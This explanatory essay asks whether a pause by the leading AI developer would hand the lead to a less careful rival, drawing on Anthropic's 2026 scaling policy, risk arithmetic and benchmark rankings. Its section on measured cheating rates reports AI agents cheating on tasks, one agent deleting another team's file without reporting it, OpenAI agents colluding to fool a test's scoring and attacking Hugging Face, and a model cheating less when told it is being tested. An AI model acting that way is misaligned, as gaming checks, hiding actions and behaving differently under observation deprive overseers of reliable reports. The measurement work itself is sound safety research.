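# Which AI developer would take the lead if the leading developer paused

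## The claim that a pause hands the lead to someone else

According to the replaceability argument, a careful AI developer that pauses achieves nothing, or does harm, because a less careful rival takes its place. Companies that warn about the dangers of AI while building it often answer their critics this way. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave a version of the argument in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop developing any model that it could not make acceptably safe. The argument is hard to check because it depends on what other companies would do next.

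### The developers and what they build

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the program processes enormous quantities of text and other data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The long first stage, pretraining, uses thousands of specialised chips. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, write software or work through long problems. Releasing a model means giving people outside the company access to it. Most leading American firms keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish the weights of some models, known as open-weight models, so that anyone can download and run them.

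The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that works at or near it. The leader is the developer with the most capable model, whether or not the public can use that model. As of December 2026, the main developers in the West are Anthropic; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have all published open-weight models.

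### Three kinds of pause

A pause can mean that a developer stops training stronger models, stops using its strongest model in its own work, or stops releasing models to the public. These pauses have very different effects on who leads.

When a leading developer stops training, its best model stops improving while rivals gain on it. Anthropic did this on a small scale in November 2026, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

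Stopping internal use matters because models now do much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with using no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. A company that trained such a model but didn't use it internally would still lose a good deal of speed. Lotz reported that Anthropic has adopted a mild form of this restraint as an experiment, waiting 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

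A developer that withholds a model from release loses customers and revenue, but this doesn't move the frontier, and the developer can keep working on its next model. Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly in April 2026, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's researchers had been working with the model since at least March. At the end of November, Anthropic again held back the general release of new advanced models, this time so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

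A rival whose products become better than those the leader is selling during such a period has not necessarily overtaken the leader. The rival may win the leader's customers and could eventually use their money to buy chips and hire researchers, but that is a slower way to reach the frontier. The replaceability argument therefore applies most directly to a halt in training, to some extent to a halt in internal use, and only indirectly to a decision not to release.

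### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. If the leader pauses, at least one capable rival carries on.
2. Before long, that rival builds the systems that the leader held back from building.
3. The rival takes fewer precautions than the leader would have taken.
4. Once behind, the leader loses some of its means of making AI safer, such as research on the most capable models and influence over other companies.

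From these it follows that the pause leaves the world no safer and perhaps less safe.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the milder conclusion, that a pause achieves nothing, though this depends on what "before long" means. If the nearest rival is six months behind and keeps its current pace, a long pause still delays the frontier by about six months, and someone who thinks safety research needs time will count that delay as a gain. The stronger conclusion, that a pause does harm, also requires premise 3 or premise 4.

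Premise 3 compares the leader with its rival, so it can fail if the rival is more careful than its critics suppose or the leader is less careful than it believes. After Anthropic changed its policy in February, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* judged that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had robust commitments against releasing AI that they themselves assess as highly dangerous. Written commitments are only part of how a company behaves, but on that measure the gap between the three had narrowed. The argument also runs into difficulty when more than one company makes it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. If each of these firms were the one most likely to replace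 the other, premise 3 could be true for at most one of them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fullest defence of Premise 4. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is workable and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Amodei believes the mechanism works best for a leading company. He concedes that it also works to some extent for one that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

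The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responded to these concessions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that a company that races to the frontier to set an example also induces others to race, and that it could set the example from second place or a shared first place. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, which makes it plausible that Anthropic has influence but doesn't show how much it would keep if it fell to second place. Premise 4 probably holds in a weak form. A paused leader would lose some influence, but a further argument is needed to show that the loss outweighs what the pause gained.

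### How Anthropic used the argument in February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of model capability with required safeguards and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

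That commitment applied whatever rivals did, but it was never irrevocable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly raised the possibility of dropping key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

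Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the undertaking. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but no one gains by holding back alone. Anthropic reasoned that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe, with "the developers with the weakest protections" in a position where they "would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. This is nearly the whole replaceability argument, with premises 3 and 4 in a single sentence. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

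Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw no sense in the company making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor.

The public announcement had a different emphasis. In it, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision: tests could not show conclusively whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for joint action; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the safeguards planned for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". None of these reasons depends on a rival taking over. A reader who rejects the replaceability argument could still accept that the old promise had become impractical,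 though a promise to pause when safeguards are out of reach is most useful when that happens.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, still contains the passage about the weakest protections, with only a small grammatical correction earlier in the sentence. On the policy's web page, last updated on 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

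### What the policy still promises

Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, which depend on the state of the competition. Appendix A of the policy sets them out as scenarios. In the scenario headed "Anthropic in the lead", the company has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". The appendix does not specify how many months that means.

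A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

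Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The first half of the scenario is arguably in place, since the appendix covers models that the company will "imminently develop".

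The second half looks much weaker. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and without that evidence the promise does not bind.

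In another scenario, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, and to delay until it can. This applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless company among them is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, so the policy depends on the least careful one, which Anthropic does not identify.

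Outside these scenarios, Anthropic can choose whether to pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it may consider pausing in other cases too, and under the current text it "would strongly consider" doing so to improve the safety of its models. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a report comparing its capabilities and safeguards with those of "relevant competitors", and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This rule at least requires Anthropic to support the replaceability argument with evidence.

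### The offer to pause together

A pause should not hand rivals the lead if they pause too. Anthropic accepted this in June 2026, when Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that Anthropic would expect to join such a slowdown once its closest rivals had slowed as well and outsiders could confirm it. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark thought checking would be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

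Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the offer was "a genuine call to slow down", and the magazine noted that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Giansiracusa also thought the plan was impossible, less because of China than because "Elon Musk would never slow down." By November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still argued for a slower pace.

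Anthropic conceded in the June essay that one company could pause immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic wants. The essay did not name the new front-runner, though it also warned that "the least cautious actors" could catch up. In the policy, the concern is the developers with the weakest protections. For Amodei it is authoritarian states, and for Giansiracusa the obvious holdout is Musk. These descriptions refer to different organisations, some of them months further from the frontier than others, so they could not all take the lead. Whether a pause by the leader would make matters worse depends on which developer would be in front some months later.

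## Why the next-best laboratory matters more than the average competitor

Judging what a pause would do means comparing a future in which the leading developer carries on with one in which it stops. If it stops for long enough, one particular developer takes the lead, so the relevant comparison is between the leader and that developer. A leader that instead compares itself with its competitors in general, or with the one it trusts least, can easily reach the opposite conclusion.

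### The runner-up in career choice and economics

Philosophers and career advisers have studied the same comparison for people choosing jobs. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire one of its many other applicants, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves one extra life a week.

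Only the runner-up counts in this subtraction. The average applicant might have saved six lives and the worst none, but neither would have got the job. According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the next-best candidate would probably have had similar values and skills to the person hired, which keeps the difference small.

Economists use the same logic when they define opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up, not the average of all the alternatives. It also explains the price in a second-price auction. If three people would pay 100, 90 and 20 for a painting, the highest bidder wins but pays 90, and the bid of 20 doesn't affect the price. The winner pays 90 because the painting would otherwise have gone to the person who valued it at that amount.

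AI developers differ from job applicants in two ways. A charity ranks applicants by how well they would do the job, so the runner-up is usually almost as good as the person hired. AI developers are ranked by what their models can do, so the second-placed developer may be much more or much less careful than the leader. Rival developers are also already at work. An applicant who isn't hired does something else, but OpenAI keeps building models even when Anthropic is ahead. If the leader carries on, both systems get built, the rival's some months after the leader's.

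The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours promoted this reasoning in its early days and later retreated from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes presenting the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The simple version leaves out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that the best candidate may be far better than the next, and that the person who would have taken the job does something else, which has its own effects.

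Each of these complications has a counterpart in AI. Rivals may be unable for some months to build what the leader chose not to build. The successor may be much less careful than the leader. The leader's customers, staff and chips may go to other developers. 80,000 Hours concluded that replaceability makes a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". It also concluded that nobody can tell how much smaller the impact is without studying the particular case.

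### The change in risk

With several possible successors, the subtraction becomes a weighted average:

change in risk = (p₁ × R₁) + (p₂ × R₂) + … + (pₙ × Rₙ) − R₀

Here p₁ is the probability that rival 1 leads at some chosen time after the pause begins, and R₁ is the risk of catastrophe if it does. R₀ is the risk if the present leader stays ahead. The probabilities add up to 1, and a positive result means the pause raises the risk. If the paused leader might still be ahead at the chosen time, it joins the list with its own risk, which moves the result towards zero. Each R must cover the whole industry, including the developers behind the leader.

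Suppose the risk is 10 under the present leader, and would be 9 under rival A, 14 under rival B and 30 under rival C. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A is closest to the leader in capability and C is furthest.

| Assumption about who takes over | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average competitor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +7.7 |
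| The worst competitor | 0 | 0 | 1 | +20 |
| The next-best, for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The next-best, most likely | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +1.3 |

Talking about what "competitors" would do means using the first row, where a firm that is far behind has the same chance of taking the lead as one that is close. Anthropic's warning that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace corresponds to the second row, if it means that those developers would lead. But if A is sure to take over, the pause lowers the risk slightly.

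The last row is the most realistic, and it shows that a careful runner-up is not enough to justify a pause. A's lower risk takes 0.7 points off the total. B adds 1 point, and so does C, although C has only a one in twenty chance of leading. If A and C were the only candidates, the pause would become harmful once C's chance rose above 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A very careless developer therefore affects the total even when it is unlikely to lead, in proportion to its chance of leading. Whether C's chance is 2% or 10% could determine whether a pause would be harmful, and a leader that names no successor has given no estimate of that chance.

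The result is equally sensitive to the leader's estimate of the risk under its own lead. If that risk were actually 12 rather than 10, the last row would change from +1.3 to −0.7. A company has reasons to think well of its own precautions, so even crude outside measurements are useful.

### Measured cheating rates

Nobody can directly measure the risk of catastrophe under each developer, but we can measure some of the behaviour that contributes to it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space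 in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. If Anthropic is the leader and pauses, and OpenAI is its nearest rival, the model most likely to replace Claude at the frontier cheats less often than Claude does. In that case, it would be misleading to judge the pause by the worst rival or by the average of the three, which is about 20%, nearly five times Claude's rate.

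With the earlier weights of 0.7 for OpenAI, 0.25 for Google and 0.05 for xAI, the expected rate is 5.1%, one percentage point above Claude's. xAI accounts for half of that 5.1% despite its small weight. The invented scores followed the same pattern, with a large increase when the comparison is with the average competitor, a small decrease when it is with the nearest rival, and a slight increase when the other two are also given some chance.

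These rates describe one kind of behaviour and can't stand in for overall risk. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its range as 1.2% to 7.8%, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be much smaller or larger than it looks. Rankings change with the test, too. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Models from one company can differ more than companies do. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, a higher rate than Grok's. Few people would call OpenAI the safer company because of its 0.8% cheating rate, given what its agents had done a few months earlier. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring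 of a cybersecurity test. In the same episode, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

An earlier test put the two companies in the opposite order. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, examined models on hacking exercises with strict rules about which systems they could touch. Every model broke the rules some of the time. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), lists rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. By these figures, going from Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised the rate by nearly five percentage points.

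AISI also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. This supports assessing a developer's caution separately from its capability, rather than inferring how it would behave from benchmarks that suggest it would be the successor.

Tests may also make some models look better behaved than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57% and 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. If the effect is real, Claude's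 low score on a public test could be partly due to cues that it was being tested, which would make the comparison with OpenAI even less reliable.

xAI's Grok accounts for 50.9 of the 59.7 percentage points that go into the alarming average for competitors, so that average is little use for predicting the effects of a pause unless xAI has a real chance of taking the lead. The measurements don't establish that OpenAI would be a safer leader than Anthropic.

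### How the length of the pause changes the successor

During a pause, a rival that starts further back but improves faster can overtake the leader's nearest rival and be in front when the pause ends.

Suppose the leader normally makes one month of progress per month and then stops improving. Rival A is 2 months of progress behind and improves at the leader's normal pace. Rival B is 4 months of progress behind but makes 1.5 months of progress every month. Rival C is too far behind to catch up. The table shows each developer's position relative to the leader's capability on the day of the pause.

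| Time since the pause began | Paused leader | Rival A | Rival B | Leader if it had not paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 0 | −0.5 | −1.75 | +1.5 |
| 3 months | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |
| 6 months | 0 | +4 | +5 | +6 |

Six weeks into the pause, no rival has passed the leader. A passes it at two months and still leads at three. B catches up with A at four months and leads at six. Using the earlier risk scores, the change in risk is −1 with A in the lead at three months and +4 with B in the lead at six. This difference comes only from the length of the pause, because the developers and their safety practices are the same in both cases.

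The leader's lead is the time the first rival to catch up needs to reach the leader's present capability. A pause shorter than this leaves the ranking unchanged while it lasts. In this example the lead is two months. B starts 4 months of progress behind but covers that gap in 2 months and 20 days, so the time a rival needs depends on its speed as well as its starting gap.

Even a pause too short to change any rank shrinks the leader's margin. A six-week pause cuts its lead over A from two months to two weeks. B is gaining half a month every month and would catch the leader after eight months without a pause. A six-week pause brings that forward to month five. B would be in front after month eight either way, so the present leader is the wrong baseline for any later date. A leader that expects a faster rival to overtake it soon therefore can't attribute all the risk of that rival's leadership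 to the pause.

Lotz reported a pretraining delay at Anthropic that was about as long as the shortest pause in the table. Anthropic could still improve its existing models during that time, so rivals would gain less on it than on a leader that had stopped completely. If Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, six weeks could be shorter or longer than Anthropic's lead.

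### The delay that remains when the leader loses its place

The risk formula includes who leads but not when powerful systems arrive. In the example, the frontier doesn't move for the first two months of the pause, because no other developer has caught up with the leader. A then takes the lead and reaches each new level of capability two months later than the original leader would have. The delay stays at two months until B passes A, four months into the pause. It then shrinks to one month by the sixth month and to zero by the eighth, when B would have taken the lead even without the pause.

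The pause can therefore delay the frontier by at most the time the first rival needs to catch up. Pausing for a year instead of three months wouldn't increase the delay in this example, though it would leave the leader much further behind.

The value of a two-month delay depends on how people use it. In the last row of the first table, the pause raises the risk from 10 to 11.3. To cancel that increase, researchers, companies and governments would have to use the extra time to cut the risk by about 12%. This might be possible if a good safety method were nearly ready, or if a government needed a few weeks to finish preparing for a new kind of cyberattack. It seems unlikely if everyone simply waited. A leader that moved its staff and chips from training to safety research would have a better case for pausing than one that left them idle.

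### Harm from developers that don't lead

A developer in third or fourth place can still do damage. It could release a model with poor safeguards, have its weights stolen, or give other developers an excuse to lower their standards. Critics of the next-best comparison may therefore feel that it is too lenient on the worst developers.

Most of this danger exists whether or not the leader pauses. Suppose C would contribute 5 points of risk from its present position. The leader's score of 10 and A's score of 9 both include those 5 points, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. Only the extra harm that C does because of the pause should count against pausing. C could do extra harm if, for instance, it won the leader's customers and used their money to grow.

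C might also make the new leader less careful. If A took the lead with C close behind, A might shorten its safety tests to stay in front. If that raised A's risk score from 9 to 12, the change in risk would go from −1 to +2, even though C never led. This is probably the most defensible version of Anthropic's claim about the weakest protections, because a careless developer can influence the pace of a race without winning it. But the same pressure already affects the present leader. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because of what competitors were doing. Anyone making this argument has to show that A would relax its precautions under pressure more than the present leader already has.

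The leader's head start may also have protective value, because a developer that reaches a capability first can use it for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before less careful firms have models that can exploit them. If the leader pauses training, it can still use its existing models this way, and rivals will reach the level of those models no sooner than they otherwise would, unless they speed up in response. But the leader gives up early access to the next level of capability, which A will reach first.

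### The influence that a former leader loses

A leader that drops to second place loses some influence and can no longer study the most capable model. How much this matters depends on how far it falls behind. In the example, the old leader is one month of progress behind after a three-month pause and five months behind after a six-month pause. A one-month gap would rule out little research, because the old leader still has its own best model to study. A five-month gap could matter more, especially if new kinds of behaviour appear only in the newest systems.

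This loss belongs in the successor's risk score, which should describe a world where A leads and the old leader is behind. If A is certain to take over and its score of 9 omits the loss, the pause would be harmful only if the loss were worth more than 1 point. The pause could also increase the old leader's influence, since a company that gave up revenue for safety might be more credible when asking others to do the same. There is little evidence about the size of either effect, so a leader that relies on this argument should at least state how long it intends to pause.

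### Harm that someone else would do anyway

All of these calculations assume that a developer should judge a pause only by its consequences, which is false under many moral theories. 80,000 Hours pointed out that on most non-consequentialist views, it is wrong to harm someone even if another person would otherwise do so. For example, it would be wrong to shoot a man even if a hired killer were about to shoot him anyway.

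MacAskill argued that an engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her in the job than it would with her replacement. If it emits less, even the people the company harms benefit from her decision. But he did not extend this defence to careers he called reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, where he thought the moral reasons against taking the job were much stronger. A developer that justifies building a dangerous system by saying someone worse would build it anyway is comparing itself to the engineer. Its harshest critics think it is more like the hit man, so they would not excuse the leader for continuing even if a more careless developer would take its place.

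## What benchmarks say about who is second

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so testing organisations combine several into an index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models independently, publishes a closely watched index. In mid-November 2026 it ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65 points. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62, five more than its predecessor. A day later, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's new model at 61.

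On these figures, OpenAI is the most likely successor if Anthropic pauses. But Google is only one point behind, and a gap that small depends heavily on how the index works.

### How the indices work

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. A program can grade some tasks, but others need judgement. In AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, agents write business documents using thousands of source files, and AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google help grade the results. Using judges from three companies limits the advantage a model might get from being graded by one from the same family.

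The choice of weights can decide who comes first. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). One component, worth 5% of the index, rewards models for declining to answer a factual question instead of guessing. Carbon's rate of wrong guesses was 11%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5, a difference worth about two points on the index (39% of 5). Without this component, Opus 5.5 would probably have kept first place.

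Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a different approach. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, even though few models have taken all of them. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark, which in its usual form is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can appear on one scale if other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch also publishes a range around each model's score, which is useful when two models are close.

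Most leads on Epoch AI's index have been short. Epoch reports that GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### How often the order changed in 2026

In January, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as tied at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic took first place in February, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but lost it to Google the same month, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The table compares the leader with the best model from any other developer on selected dates.

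| Date in 2026 | First place | Best model from another developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (50) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (49) | 1 |
| Late February | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (57) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (53) | 4 |
| 16 June | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (60) | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (55) | 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, and xAI, Grok 4.6 (both 61) | 5 |
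| 9 September | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Tied for first | 0 |
| 27 October | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (57) | 1 |
| 28 October | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 1 |
| 18 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | 3 |

First place passed between companies at least five times. The highest-ranked developer other than Anthropic was OpenAI in January, Google in February and OpenAI again in June, and OpenAI and xAI were tied at the start of September. Someone using the index to pick Anthropic's successor would have chosen OpenAI on 27 October and Google a day later.

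Google's rise was the most abrupt. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind the two leaders and also Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Meta's chief AI officer wrote "gemini who?" that week (Fortune, 2026). Less than eight weeks later, Google was first. It had spent months releasing only new versions of Flash, its cheaper and faster line, while customers waited for a flagship model that its chief executive had promised for June. The September ranking therefore reflected Google's release schedule as well as its ability, and would have been a poor guide to who could take the lead by the end of October.

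Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing benchmarks with harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 57 points in February but had 30 on the version in use at the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A new version can also change the gap between two existing models. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had 53 points on 30 September, but Astra had 57 and Argon 50 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version four weeks later.

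### Converting a score gap into months

Pauses are measured in months, so to interpret a three-point gap we need to know how long a rival would take to close it. One way to estimate this is from recent progress. On the current version of the index, the best score rose from 57 for GPT-6 Astra in early September to 65 for Fable 5.2 in mid-November, or about 3.5 points a month. OpenAI's own best score rose by five points over the same period, or about 2.2 points a month. At those rates, OpenAI would need roughly four to six weeks to reach Fable 5.2's present score.

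Release dates also suggest a short lead. Anthropic's best score was 59 until November, when it released Fable 5.2, which scored above 62. That model had been public for less than three weeks when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 62 on 17 November.

These estimates assume steady progress, but progress comes in jumps as new models are released. Google gained nine points between Argon and Carbon in four weeks, then only one or two more with Neon three weeks later. The distances between models are also less reliable than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from public benchmark scores, then removed benchmarks whose questions the models may have seen during training. The ranking hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but the distances between models changed more. This is only weak evidence that the order of the top three is reliable, because a ranking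 of many models can stay almost the same while two neighbours swap places.

METR, an independent evaluator, uses a measure that is easier to convert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival improves at that pace, its distance from the leader is:

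months behind = 3.6 × log₂(leader's time horizon ÷ rival's time horizon)

The longest time horizon METR reported for a public model in November was 27 hours. Suppose the leader is at that level and horizons double every 3.6 months. A rival at half the leader's horizon would be 3.6 months behind. A rival at 60%, or about 16 hours, would be 0.74 of a doubling behind, which is about 2.7 months, and a rival at 80% would be 1.2 months behind.

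The calculation depends on the rival continuing to improve at the measured rate, and on METR testing both models on comparable tasks. The doubling time is also uncertain. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and grew to 27 hours over the next 20 months, which implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months, although METR changed its tasks along the way. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, a rival at 60% is 3.1 months behind instead of 2.7.

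Errors in the horizons matter more. If the measured ratio of 60% were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 30% to 120%, and the rival could be anywhere from more than six months behind the leader to about a month ahead. The factor of two is illustrative, but errors that large are plausible when models can do tasks that take a skilled person several days.

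### Who is second at what

Which developer is second depends on the kind of work. Coding is especially important because models now write much of the software that companies use to build the next model. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, contains 132 tasks from open-source projects and grades a model's changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, while its smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied with two OpenAI models at 42%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

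Artificial Analysis has a separate coding index that tests each model inside a coding agent, the software that lets it edit files and run programs. In November, Neon scored 59 points on this index, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra. If coding ability decides who builds the next frontier model, Google has a better chance of succeeding Anthropic than its third place overall suggests.

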